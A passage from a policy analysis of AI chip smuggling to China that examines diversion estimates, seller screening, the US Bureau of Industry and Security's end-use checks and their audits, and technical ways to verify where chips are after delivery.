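| Epoch AI | 2025 | 480,000 H100-equivalents | 189,000 to 1.3 million |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

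Much of the difference comes from assumptions about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer B200s and B300s, while ChinaTalk assumes more H100s. A B200 has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100.

The estimates are also sensitive to single cases. The Super Micro indictment raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000. Grunewald and Fist's estimate for 2024 rose even more. In October 2023 they saw a 50% chance that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024, and their later estimate for that year was eleven times as high.

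The three similar medians are not independent measurements. ChinaTalk's total includes the CNAS estimate, Epoch AI's resale method uses the CNAS ranges for dealers and sales, and all three estimates rely heavily on the same news investigations.

Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online platforms and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. They call this data patchy and probably unreliable because some listings may be fake and large deals probably never appear online. Overall, the evidence makes it very likely that tens of thousands of chips got through and fairly likely that hundreds of thousands did. It doesn't show the share of diverters that sellers turned away.

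### Nvidia's denials and the replies

Nvidia long said publicly that it had seen no sign of a problem. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion, arguing that the company's newest systems weigh nearly two tons and are easy to track.

The weight argument applies only to the largest systems. Many reported cases involve eight-chip servers, which two people can lift, or individual chips on cards. Weight also does little to stop a company that pays a freight forwarder to collect the goods, which is how the alleged schemes usually worked.

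After Reuters found restricted chips in Chinese tenders in 2024, Nvidia said the tenders were for products widely available before the restrictions, did not show that any partner had broken the rules, and were "a negligible fraction of the products sold worldwide", according to the South China Morning Post. Reuters couldn't determine whether the sellers had used old stock, so Nvidia may have been right about those chips.

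But a negligible share of Nvidia's sales could be a large share of China's computing power. Epoch AI's median estimate of diverted computing power is only 3% of the world total but about a third of China's. Nvidia could therefore be right that nearly all of its chips go where they should, even if the controls fail at much of their purpose.

Gregory Allen told a US House committee in written testimony that journalists at The Information had interviewed members of eight smuggling networks, each of which provided evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. This may overstate what the networks did. Epoch AI's database includes only three brokers with deals that large, and Grunewald and Fist describe the same reporting as interviews with eight smugglers.

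Steve Burke, editor of the technology outlet Gamers Nexus, made a three-hour documentary that traced the smuggling chain and included people in mainland China speaking on the record, according to Lawfare. The documentary shows that a smuggling trade exists, but can't show how large it is.

Nvidia's own actions also suggest that it took the possibility of diversion seriously. By December 2024 it had asked Super Micro and Dell to check that customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025). Such checks may have been a routine precaution, so they don't prove that Nvidia knew of any diversion, but they make it harder to argue that diversion wasn't worth looking into.

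Nvidia has continued to dispute individual allegations. Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* reports that Nvidia denied Megaspeed had ties to China, although US authorities were investigating Megaspeed. By May 2026, Nvidia had generally shifted from saying there is no evidence of diversion to arguing that diversion isn't worthwhile. In its statement in Gerut's article, Nvidia calls unlawful diversion "a recipe for failure", because it won't service or support the systems, and describes enforcement as rigorous and effective.

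### Undercover tests of sellers

The most direct way to measure how often sellers refuse suspicious buyers is to pose as one. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, did this in 2008 and 2009. Its investigators incorporated a fake company, gave it a website, rented mailboxes in the United States and tried to buy export-controlled goods (Kutz 2009, *Military And Dual-Use Technology*).

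They report twelve cases. In ten they bought the item, in one a distributor lent them two encrypted military radios, and in one they got a price quote for an oscilloscope and confirmed that they could have bought it. The purchases included a $735 high-voltage switch that can detonate nuclear weapons and a sensor suitable for smart bombs. Several sellers offered to supply more, including up to 100 more switches.

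Some sellers did check the buyer. The seller of an F-16 engine computer searched public records for the fictitious buyer and found nothing suspicious. A body armor distributor noticed that the billing and shipping addresses differed, so it called the credit card company, which confirmed that the card was valid. A night-vision distributor sold only to the military and police, but it let the fake company get around this restriction by signing up as a reseller.

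GAO then mailed dummy versions of some items to a country known as a transit point for smuggled technology. The investigators used plain boxes and false shipping documents, and US customs inspected none of the parcels. Officials told GAO that they couldn't search every package leaving the country.

The test has important limits. Sellers had no legal duty to check domestic buyers, and one manufacturer correctly said that the order had raised none of the Commerce Department's red flags. GAO doesn't say how many sellers turned it away, so the twelve cases don't show a 100% success rate. The purchases also cost at most $3,600, and a seller would probably look harder at a $400,000 order for AI servers. Hao Global's case is the most like GAO's test, because the company also bought from a domestic supplier and shipped the goods abroad itself.

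A much larger experiment tested companies that set up other companies for clients. For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 of these corporate service providers in 182 countries. The emails came from 21 fictitious consultants who wanted to form a company confidentially and asked what identity documents they would need. International standards require that authorities be able to trace a company to its real owner, so a provider should have asked for certified identification.

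The researchers assigned the emails to providers at random, so differences in the replies would show whether providers reacted to risk. Some emails came from a consultant in a low-risk country such as Norway or New Zealand. Others came from a consultant on government procurement in a country with a reputation for corruption, or from someone in Saudi Arabia who worked with Muslim charities and came from a country associated with terrorism.

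Of the providers that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none. In the international sample, 8.7% of the low-risk emails produced an offer with no identification, compared with 8.9% of the corruption emails, so the signs of corruption made essentially no difference. The rate was lower for the terrorism emails, at 5.4%. Offering to pay extra for confidentiality reduced the share of providers asking for certified documents from 19% to 14%.

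About half of the international providers and more than three-quarters of the American ones never answered. Some might have ignored the inquiry because the customer seemed suspicious, so the researchers also sent them a harmless one. The vast majority ignored that too, which suggests that providers rarely stayed silent to screen out suspicious customers.

A persistent customer may still succeed even if most approaches fail. Counting unanswered emails, about 8.4% of international approaches led to an offer of an untraceable company. If each approach independently has that chance, someone who writes to 30 providers has a 93% chance of getting at least one such offer.

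Stricter rules don't seem to have helped much. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports on a repeat in 2020 and 2021, with about 5,400 approaches. The share of offers without identification rose from 8.7% to 10%, and refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. The two rounds used different pools of providers, so neither change is strong evidence of a trend. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) found that official ratings of a country's ownership rules explained less than 4% of the variation in what providers there did. In a follow-up survey, about 70% of providers didn't know the international standards.

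*Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) extended the approach to banks, which generally face closer supervision. The researchers formed real shell companies with different risk profiles and tried to open accounts for them. According to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, they contacted 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries, and signs of terrorist financing led to more refusals and unanswered emails. Screening can therefore respond to risk, at least when the warning sign is blatant and firms have been told for years to look for it.

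These experiments measured whether firms asked for identification, and a chip smuggler may be willing to show a real passport. They also involved much smaller sums than a server order. The experiments suggest that shell companies are easy to get, but they didn't measure how often chip sellers refuse orders.

Nobody seems to have published a similar test of companies that sell AI chips. BIS or GAO could run one by sending sellers fake orders for two servers, some with red flags and some without, and canceling before payment. If 300 of the orders had red flags and sellers refused 70% of those, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. The orders without red flags would show how often sellers turn away honest buyers.

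### Why most flagged buyers are honest

When diverters are rare, a screen can catch most of them and still flag more innocent buyers than diverters.

Suppose 1,000 new small companies order AI servers and 30 of them plan to divert the chips. The screen flags 70% of the diverters, or 21 companies. It also wrongly flags 10% of the 970 honest buyers, or 97 companies. A compliance officer who investigates all 118 flagged buyers will find that only about 18% are diverters.

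All of these numbers are assumptions. If only 10 of the 1,000 buyers were diverters, about 7% of those flagged would be diverters, and if 100 were, 44% would be. The 10% false-flag rate may be too low. Some of BIS's red flags apply to almost every new company, so a seller that followed them mechanically would flag nearly all 1,000.

Diverters can also learn what the screen looks for. They might buy a company registered before October 2022, give it a better website or rent a rack in a real data center. If the screen then catches only 30% of them, it flags nine diverters along with the same 97 honest buyers, and the share of flagged buyers who are diverters falls to 8%.

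A second check on the flagged buyers helps a great deal if it uses different evidence. For example, the seller could contact the end user for each of the 118 buyers in the original example, using a phone number it found itself. If this correctly identifies 80% of the diverters and clears 90% of the honest buyers, the seller refuses about 17 diverters and 10 honest buyers.

| Screen | Diverters flagged or refused | Honest buyers flagged or refused | Share who are diverters | Diverters approved |
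|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check that catches 70% | 21 | 97 | 18% | 9 |
| One check after diverters adapt | 9 | 97 | 8% | 21 |
| Second check on the 118 flagged buyers | 17 | 10 | 63% | 13 |

The second check clears 87 honest companies that the first one flagged, but it also clears four diverters. It can't catch the nine diverters that passed the first check, because the seller doesn't look at them again. It also works only if it uses new evidence, and a second form signed by the buyer would mostly repeat the first.

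In the original example, 882 companies pass the screen, and about 1% of them are diverters, compared with 3% of companies before screening.

### Counting chips instead of companies

The number of diverters stopped can be a poor guide to the number of chips stopped. Suppose 27 of the 30 diverters order 16 chips each and the other three order 2,400 each. A screen that catches 21 of the small buyers and none of the large ones has a refusal rate of 70% but stops only 336 of 7,632 chips, or about 4%. A screen that catches only the three large buyers has a refusal rate of 10% but stops 94% of the chips.

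A refused buyer can also go to another seller. If each seller independently has a 70% chance of catching a diverter, a diverter that tries five sellers has an 83% chance of getting past at least one. The chance would be lower if the same weakness, such as a nonexistent end user, exposed the buyer every time. Even then, the sellers' records would show five successful screenings for what was only one company.

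The group in the Georgia case allegedly kept trying after its first order was refused. In March 2024, according to court records that Gerut describes, Matthew Kelly drafted a message seeking partners to find Chinese buyers or customers willing to act as a front. Stanley Yi Zheng allegedly told him to remove every mention of China. The group's second order was for another 500 servers.

A better measure would therefore be the number of chips that screening keeps out of China after refused buyers have tried other sellers, though no seller can calculate this from its own records.

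### Deterrence, added cost and honest buyers

Detection rates also leave out companies that never place an order because they expect to fail. Suppose 100 companies consider diverting chips and 70 give up when they learn what the seller will ask for. If the seller then catches nine of the remaining 30, its detection rate is only 30%, but screening has stopped 79 of the 100. There is no good estimate of how many companies give up this way.

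Screening can also make smuggling more expensive, since smugglers have to pay for shell companies, false papers, brokers and rented space. Epoch AI says smuggled hardware may sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At those prices, a buyer with $100 million gets $50 million to $67 million worth of hardware. The buyer also gets no support from Nvidia, and ChinaTalk says it is unclear how usable many smuggled chips are in large clusters.

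It isn't clear how much of this cost comes from screening. Part of the markup is the brokers' profit, and part would exist under any ban. Grunewald and Fist reviewed news reports and found that smuggled chips didn't cost substantially more than chips bought legally in the United States, and that delivery in 2024 took weeks. High markups also attract smugglers. Grunewald and Fist estimate that the profits from three reported cases were more than double BIS's annual export enforcement budget of about $55 million.

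Screening can delay orders from honest companies. In the original example, the screen flags 97 of them. If each has ordered two servers for a total of $400,000, the seller holds up about $39 million of legitimate business to find $8 million of diverted orders. A short delay may do little harm, but a young company that has promised its customer a delivery date could lose the contract.

Sellers don't have to weigh that harm. A distributor that keeps 5% of a two-server order earns $20,000, while the largest civil penalty could be $800,000, twice the value of the goods. If 18% of flagged buyers are diverters, investigators discover a quarter of the diversions, and BIS always imposes the full penalty, the expected penalty for shipping to a flagged buyer is about $36,000. A distributor that cared only about money would then refuse all 118 flagged buyers, including the 97 honest ones. If BIS imposed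 the full penalty in only a quarter of discovered cases, the expected penalty would fall to $9,000, and the same distributor would ship to all of them.

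## Government end-use checks

A seller usually has to judge a buyer from a distance, but the US government can send an official to visit in person. BIS makes two kinds of end-use check. In a pre-license check, an official finds out whether a foreign company is genuine before BIS decides on a license application. In a post-shipment verification, an official visits after delivery to confirm that the goods arrived and the company is using them as declared. BIS can do this even for shipments that needed no license.

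BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025 (the year to 30 September 2025), 54 before shipment and 1,786 after, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) reports 1,033 checks in 2013 and 1,509 in 2023, so the volume has grown quite quickly.

These checks cover everything BIS controls, including firearms and laboratory equipment as well as chips. BIS doesn't appear to have published how many of the 1,840 concerned AI chips, or how many had unfavorable results. The nearest figure is in *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. A senior BIS enforcement official told the subcommittee's staff that, on average, about 25% of checks either found a problem or couldn't be completed.

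### From shipping record to site visit

Suppose a reseller in California ships two AI servers to a company in Kuala Lumpur. The export filing gives BIS the names of the parties and a description of the goods. A BIS specialist searches these filings, along with license records and intelligence reports, for shipments that look likely to be diverted. If the specialist proposes a check and a supervisor approves it, BIS notifies the Malaysian government, the company or both. The specialist also asks the reseller for documents such as the invoice and the air waybill.

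An export control officer then makes the visit. These officers are BIS special agents posted to US embassies and consulates, and they carried out about 88% of the checks in fiscal 2025. In Kuala Lumpur, the officer would ask to see the servers and find out how the company is using them. For countries that no officer covers, BIS sends two agents from the United States, who usually make 25 to 30 checks in a week, according to the Senate subcommittee. That is five or six per working day, which leaves little time to examine a data center.

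Advance notice of a check helps an honest company find its paperwork, but it also gives a dishonest one time to prepare a deception, as the alleged conspirators in the Super Micro case did with dummy servers.

After the visit, the officer writes a trip report and recommends one of three ratings. The specialist enters the result in BIS's case system, and a supervisor makes the final decision. The table draws on the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (May 2026), which examined checks related to Russia and Belarus.

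| Rating | Meaning | What BIS should do next | Russia and Belarus checks, fiscal 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable | The company is using the goods in line with the license and the rules | Nothing | 544 |
| Unfavorable | There are signs of a violation, such as goods sent elsewhere | Put the parties on a watch list and open an investigative lead | 38 |
| Unverified | The officer couldn't find the company, get in or establish what happened to the goods | Put the parties on the watch list and consider them for the Unverified List | 94 |

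The watch list is internal, so a distributor can't search it. BIS uses it to pick out license applications that need a closer look, so it has little effect on a company whose next order needs no license. The Unverified List is public and therefore more useful to sellers. A company on it can't receive goods under a license exception, and it must sign a statement before it receives goods that need no license.

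After an unfavorable check, BIS may also deny a license or add the company to the Entity List. Agents visit the company responsible for the violation to find out what it knew. But BIS told the Senate subcommittee in 2024 that it had never brought a case for a knowing violation based on awareness of a high probability of a violation. A seller that ignored red flags without being told of the diversion therefore seems to have faced less risk than the rules' wording suggests.

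### Why so few checks come before shipment

BIS can make a pre-license check only if somebody applies for a license. The trading company in Pune doesn't need a license for its two servers, so the government can't visit until after the servers arrive. The same was true of most orders for Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand until November 2026. The new license requirement gives BIS a chance to visit buyers in those countries before their orders arrive, but only if it has the staff. BIS processed about 30,500 license applications of all kinds in calendar 2025, or roughly 560 for each pre-license check it made in fiscal 2025.

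The timing of a check matters a great deal for shell companies. If a pre-license check goes badly, BIS can deny the license and the company never gets the chips. By the time of a post-delivery check, the chips may already be in China.

Suppose a shell company registers in January, receives two servers in March, sends them to Shenzhen in April and gives up its office in June. If a BIS specialist selects the shipment for a check the following January, the officer who visits will find an empty office and rate the check unverified. BIS will then put the company on its watch list, but this will have little effect because the company was never going to apply for a license and the people behind it will carry on under another name. The visit may still help investigators, because the shipping record also names the exporter and the freight forwarder, which may still be in business.

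An earlier visit could have exposed a customer like the one ALX Solutions named in Singapore, which wasn't at its stated address. BIS would still have to visit after delivery to catch a real company that planned to resell the servers.

### How BIS chose shipments to check

BIS issues targeting criteria every year, but its specialists applied them inconsistently. The Inspector General's auditors interviewed the eight specialists who chose the Russia and Belarus checks. Most didn't mention using the main targeting document, and one wasn't familiar with it. One specialist searched for shipments that were 12 months old, by which time a disposable shell company could already have closed, and another went back as far as five years.

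None of the specialists had prepared a risk assessment for their region, and they kept no records of why they chose one shipment over another. They searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, using filters and spreadsheets. A senior BIS official compared this to looking for a needle in a haystack. A new company's first order of two servers would be easy to miss in a spreadsheet, but a program could easily list every recipient of AI chips that had never appeared in the filings.

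The Inspector General had reported similar weaknesses in 2020. BIS responded with guides that explained how to enter data in the case system but not how to find risky shipments.

After the 2026 audit, BIS agreed to revise its guidance and training, and said it was already working on automated tools as funding allowed. It refused to assess how many high-risk shipments it should check, arguing that an arbitrary number would push officers to rush. That is a reasonable objection to a quota, but BIS could estimate how many checks would be enough without setting targets for individual officers.

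### What happened after a bad result

The same auditors reviewed 157 checks, including all 132 that BIS had rated unfavorable or unverified. In 111 of the 157, the case system lacked supporting documents such as shipping records or evidence from the visit. Specialists later produced documents for 79 of these, but for seven they couldn't find any, not even the trip report. Supervisors had therefore often decided ratings from a summary alone, so they couldn't have noticed if, for example, photographs showed the wrong model of server.

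Follow-up was also patchy. Specialists should have opened an investigative lead for each of the 38 unfavorable checks but didn't for seven. They added the party to the watch list promptly after 26 of the 94 unverified checks, late after 53 and not at all after 15. The longest delay was 706 days. In 19 cases, specialists added the party only after the auditors asked about it.

Only eight of the 94 unverified checks led to an entry on the public Unverified List. In one case, a company had ignored BIS's request for a check and had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposedly based. The officer recommended listing it, but the specialist never nominated it, which supervisors blamed on staff turnover. A seller who searched the Unverified List would not have learned that BIS had failed to find the company.

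An investigative lead also takes a long time to result in a penalty, because a case generally lasts four or five years. BIS had opened 290 cases on exports to Russia and Belarus during the period and closed only seven.

### The audit of checks in China and Hong Kong

A second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026), compares 174 post-shipment verifications in fiscal 2024 with 1,786,369 exports to China and Hong Kong, or about 1 verification per 10,000 exports.

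The denominator covers exports of every kind, so the figure doesn't mean that BIS checks 1 in 10,000 shipments of AI chips. BIS rightly objected to a similar comparison in the Russia audit, pointing out that most US exports are outside its jurisdiction and that agricultural goods don't need a national-security check. A useful rate would compare checks on AI chips with shipments of AI chips, but neither BIS nor the auditors have published those numbers.

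The comparison also provides little information about smuggling through other countries. If a server goes to China through Kuala Lumpur, any US export record probably lists Malaysia as the destination, so BIS could verify every recorded export to China and still miss that server.

The audit's findings on unfinished checks are more worrying because they don't depend on the denominator. BIS approved 642 verifications in China and Hong Kong between fiscal 2020 and 2024, and 99 of them, about 15%, were still open months or years later. BIS had never carried out 23 of those 99, which covered goods worth about $1.75 million. The published version leaves out what the goods were, so they may or may not have included chips.

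Most of the other 76 checks had taken place, but specialists hadn't finished rating them and sending them to a supervisor. BIS's guidance allows ten days for this after a favorable result and five after an unfavorable one. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year. As a result, BIS failed to start preliminary investigations in five cases and left Chinese parties off the watch list in 13.

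The case system can't send reminders, so supervisors had to look through the files one at a time, and BIS's managers learned of the backlog only from the auditors. BIS accepted both of the Inspector General's recommendations, which call for closer monitoring and regular reports to the head of enforcement. It disputed the finding that its enforcement in China and Hong Kong was inadequate, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of that work.

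### Officers in Southeast Asia

BIS's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* lists eleven officer positions, with two each in Beijing and Frankfurt and one each in New Delhi, Helsinki, Singapore, Hong Kong, Dubai, Istanbul and Taipei. The Singapore office covers Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand, Vietnam, Australia and New Zealand, according to its BIS *ECO* page.

On these figures, one officer has covered the region that many of the alleged smuggling routes run through, including four of the five countries in the November 2026 rule. If eleven officers made 88% of the checks in fiscal 2025, each averaged about 147, or nearly three a week. At that pace, the Singapore officer could make roughly 150 checks a year, spread across eight countries and all kinds of goods.

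The latest count that BIS's published postings support is one officer in the region, which may be too low for December 2026. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, asked Congress in July 2026 for money to raise the number of enforcement officials overseas from 25 to 65. Kessler didn't say where the 25 were posted, and some of the posts may be vacant.

Staffing also affects which countries BIS checks. The Senate subcommittee found that BIS could visit countries outside its officers' areas only every two or three years. Four American chip companies exported nearly 12 times as much to Armenia in 2023 as in 2021, and researchers had identified the country as a route to Russia. BIS made five Russia-related checks there in fiscal 2022 and 2023, and none in neighboring Georgia.

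### Whether more money would help

BIS's budget has grown since then. The table combines figures from BIS's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request*, Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027* and Kessler's testimony.

| Fiscal year | BIS budget | Enforcement budget | Enforcement positions | Staff overseas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $191 million | $86 million | 247 | 12 |
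| 2026 | $235 million | $122 million | 299 | 25 |
| 2027 (requested) | $450 million | $301 million | 669 | 65 |

About $55 million of the 2024 enforcement budget counted as defense-related, which is probably where Grunewald and Fist got their lower figure. The last row is only a request. For 2026, the administration asked for $303 million, but Congress provided $68 million less.

In February 2026, after Congress had approved that increase, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026) still described BIS's enforcement resources as "spread thin". BIS field agents averaged 23 cases each in 2025, according to the BIS budget request, compared with six to ten for agents doing similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations. More officers abroad would produce more leads, so BIS would also need more agents at home to investigate them.

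It is hard to judge whether 40 more officers is the right number, because GAO found that BIS hadn't made a bureau-wide workforce plan since 2016 and that its workload figures didn't show how long each task took. BIS gained 182 funded positions between 2013 and 2024, but 104 of them went to a new office that deals with foreign technology in American supply chains. Enforcement positions grew by 44%, almost the same as the 46% rise in end-use checks up to 2023. This suggests BIS has made more checks mainly by adding people, though GAO's figures can't prove it.

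Poor software can also waste staff time. The Senate subcommittee found that BIS's core computer systems dated from 2006. Some searches in the licensing database needed an exact match, so a search for "Inc." could miss a company recorded as "Incorporated". BIS estimated that modernising its systems and hiring the staff to run them would cost about $100 million.

Pre-license checks also depend on the people who handle license applications, and BIS has been losing staff. Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth* cites a Bloomberg analysis that found BIS had lost 101 employees, or 19% of its staff. In April 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* also reported licensing delays. The November rule will add applications from five more countries. Officials under pressure to clear a backlog may be reluctant to delay a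 two-server order for a visit to the buyer.

### The chance that a shell company gets a visit

A company that exists only briefly has a good chance of never meeting an inspector. The following example uses invented numbers:

- At any time, 600 small companies in a region have recently received AI servers.
- BIS makes 100 visits a year to these companies, spread evenly over the year.
- It picks companies at random and doesn't visit any of them twice.
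- A shell company stays in business for six months after its servers arrive, and BIS can visit from the first day.

BIS makes 50 visits during those six months, so the shell company has a 50 in 600 chance of getting one, or about 8%. A company that stayed for the whole year would have a 17% chance.

The assumption that BIS can visit at once is generous. If it took three months to select the shipment and arrange the visit, only 25 visits would happen while the company was still in business, and the chance would drop to about 4%. If specialists looked only at shipments at least a year old, they would have no chance of finding the company still in business.

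Better targeting would help. If 30 of the 600 companies were shells and each was three times as likely to be picked as an honest company, each shell would have a little over a 20% chance of a visit within six months. Alternatively, BIS could give every company a 50% chance within six months by making 600 visits a year, which would occupy about four officers full time at the 2025 pace.

A visit doesn't always expose a false buyer. If it did half the time, the original 8% chance of a visit would mean a 4% chance of being caught. The servers might already be gone by the time of the visit, so BIS might catch the company without recovering the chips.

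### Why the results don't give a rate of diversion

In its reply to the Russia audit, BIS argued that the checks were effective because almost 20% of them were rated unfavorable or unverified. This result shows that specialists found some companies of concern, but not that 20% of shipments were diverted, because BIS chose shipments that already looked risky.

Suppose 10,000 companies receive controlled goods and 100 of them, or 1%, divert the goods. Specialists pick 200 companies to visit, and they target well enough that 50 of the 200 are diverters. If the officers identify all 50, 25% of the checks are unfavorable. Applying that rate to all 10,000 companies would give 2,500 diverters, 25 times the true number. If the specialists got worse at targeting, the unfavorable rate would fall even though diversion hadn't changed.

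The ratings can also mislead. A check may be rated unverified because the company was fake, or because the only manager who could open the server room was on holiday. An officer may also give a favorable rating after seeing convincing replicas.

The State Department has the same problem with Blue Lantern, the program it began in 1990 to check on arms that American companies sell abroad. Embassy staff usually make these visits, which can happen before the department issues a license, between the license and the shipment, or after delivery. Nearly all arms exports need a license, so the department normally learns who the buyer is before anything ships. BIS doesn't get that notice when a distributor sells AI servers to a company in India.

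The State Department also publishes more about its results than BIS does. Its annual reports on Blue Lantern give the share of checks that came back unfavorable and the most common reasons. But the department chooses cases for their risk, according to the reports, so that share doesn't measure the overall rate of arms diversion. It also can't be used to estimate diversion of AI chips, because the goods, buyers and licensing rules differ.

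BIS could estimate the overall diversion rate by choosing some of its visits at random. If it visited 200 randomly chosen recipients of AI chips and ten couldn't account for their chips, the estimated rate would be 5%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. Random visits would catch fewer diverters than the same number of targeted ones, and the estimate would cover only companies that appear in BIS's records. The estimate would also be too low if officers mistook dummy servers for real ones.

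## Verifying chips after delivery

One BIS officer can make perhaps 150 visits a year across Southeast Asia, so officials can't track every delivered server in person. Avellar and Grunewald compare six alternatives or complements to these visits for confirming where chips are, and they think all six could be running within about a year. Besides BIS, the exporter or private auditors accredited by BIS could carry out some of them, although no accreditation system exists yet.

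| Method | Who would do it | Access it requires | Effectiveness rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing documents | BIS, exporter or auditor | Not invasive | Low |
| Fixed cameras | BIS or auditor | Relatively invasive, but only for setup | Medium |
| Video walkthrough | BIS or auditor | Relatively invasive | Medium |
| Site inspection | BIS or auditor | Invasive | High |
| Short-notice return of random chips | BIS or auditor, with the owner shipping the chips | Relatively invasive | High |
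| Location by signal delay | Chip maker, with the exporter or owner | Not invasive | High |

The ratings are the authors' judgment, not test results. A "high" rating means that state-linked buyers, companies using shells and brokers would all find the method difficult to evade. That rating seems generous for site inspections, whose effectiveness depends heavily on what the inspector does. Super Micro's auditors allegedly recorded a warehouse of dummy servers as real ones.

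Verification also depends on who has the chips. One company in Kuala Lumpur might have 16 chips in two servers, while another, a cloud company, might have 16,000 chips in 2,000 servers.

### Documents and video

The cheapest method is to pick some chips at random and follow their paperwork from the manufacturer to the data center. The checker first compares the export filing, invoice, purchase order, end-user statement and any license to see whether they list the same parties, quantities and destination. The checker then compares these papers with the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill and the receiving warehouse's log. Avellar and Grunewald think language models could do much of this work.

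Matching shipping papers show that someone recorded a delivery, but the chips may have left the next day. Tracing these papers is most useful for catching a US company that sells directly to a prohibited customer. A clerk could probably read the whole file for a company with 16 chips in an hour, but the company itself may have written the last document. Forging the file for a cloud company would be harder, because its chips would have arrived in many shipments and the forger would have to keep all the papers consistent with copies held by carriers and warehouses.

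In a video walkthrough, an employee carries a camera through the data center while an auditor watches remotely. The auditor chooses which racks to open and which serial numbers to show, and may ask the employee to hold up a code issued a moment earlier. This rules out footage recorded before the call but may not rule out video that AI generates during it, so Avellar and Grunewald also want the camera to sign its footage cryptographically with the time and location. The employee should start filming in the street, because a server room in Shenzhen can look just like one in Kuala Lumpur.

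An auditor can check two servers by video in a few minutes without paying to fly there. But a dishonest company could borrow two similar servers from another tenant in the building. Borrowing 2,000 would be hard, though the auditor would see only a sample of the servers in a hall that size. Fixed cameras might be worth installing there, with each camera in view of another so that tampering shows up. They would make little sense for two servers in a shared room, where they could also film other tenants' equipment.

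Avellar and Grunewald draw a lesson from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which relied heavily on inspecting declared facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program in the late 1980s. Chip auditors could make the same mistake. Filming only the racks that the owner shows them would confirm that those racks exist, but to find out what is missing, they need a list of chips from someone other than the owner.

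### Site inspections and how many chips to check

Before a site inspection, the owner sends the inspector its inventory with serial numbers, a plan of the racks, the receiving logs and the names of the staff who will attend. The inspector compares the inventory with the sellers' list of shipped chips, then picks chips from that list and asks to see them. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the staff's credentials, testing that the machines work, and looking for moved labels.

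BIS's own records would give the inspector only part of that list. They show how many chips sellers have declared over time, not how many are on site now. BIS already requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from data centers it has approved in advance, and it could extend this requirement to other data centers.

The inspector doesn't need to see all 16,000 chips. If a fraction f of them is missing, checking n at random finds at least one gap with a probability of about

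1 − (1 − f)^n

If a fraction f of the chips is missing, each randomly chosen chip is present with probability 1 − f. All n chips checked are present with probability (1 − f)^n, so the chance of finding at least one missing is 1 − (1 − f)^n. Reaching a 95% chance takes 29 checks if 10% of the chips are missing, 59 if 5% are missing, and 299 if 1% are missing. These numbers hardly depend on the size of the site, so the same 59 checks would work about as well on 160,000 chips.

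The formula assumes that an inspector always recognises when a chip is missing. If replicas fooled the inspector half the time, finding a 5% shortfall with 95% probability would take 119 checks instead of 59. If they always fooled the inspector, no number of checks would reveal the shortfall.

An inspector can look at every chip in a lot of 16, so the main cost is the trip. Suppose the 16,000 chips belonged to 1,000 small companies instead of one large one, and 50 of those companies had sold all their chips to China. The missing share would still be 5%, but each of the 59 checks would require a separate trip. At $5,000 per trip, the checks would cost $295,000, compared with $5,000 for one trip to the cloud company.

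The inspector would also learn less from the trips. If three of 59 chips checked at the cloud company were missing, the inspector could estimate that about 800 were missing from the whole site. If three of 59 small companies had no chips, the inspector would have found 48 missing chips and could estimate that around 5% of the other companies had none either, but would not know which ones.

A private auditor has no right to enter a foreign company's premises without its consent. The seller could make inspections a condition of sale, but each reseller would have to pass the condition on to the next buyer. Some governments may also object to Americans inspecting local businesses. The host government's own staff could make the visits instead, though BIS would have to trust them to report a large local employer that failed an inspection.

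### Serial numbers and chips that identify themselves

A serial number on a label doesn't prove which machine it is attached to, because someone can print a copy of the label or, allegedly, use a hair dryer to move the original to another machine.

Many recent AI chips can prove their identity cryptographically when they are switched on, a process called attestation. During manufacture, the chip receives a secret key, and the manufacturer keeps a certificate that lets others check signatures made with that key. An inspector sends the chip a random number to sign, then checks the signature. A replica doesn't have the key, so it can't produce a valid signature, and a recording of an earlier reply won't match the new number.

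A valid signature shows that the genuine chip replied, but not that it is in the rack in front of the inspector. A dummy server in Kuala Lumpur could pass the random number over the internet to the real chip in Shenzhen and return its reply. The inspector could prevent this by disconnecting the server from the network before the test.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first and confirming some of them by attestation, which takes longer. An inspector could easily do both for every chip in two servers. Testing a random 59 out of 16,000 chips would be more disruptive, because the cloud company would have to take customers' work off the servers involved.

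An owner who can take a chip apart may be able to copy its keys. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each chip by small physical differences in how its hardware behaves, which should be harder to copy than a key. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. These results are promising, but they are little evidence yet that the method would work on millions of chips that heat up, age and run different software.

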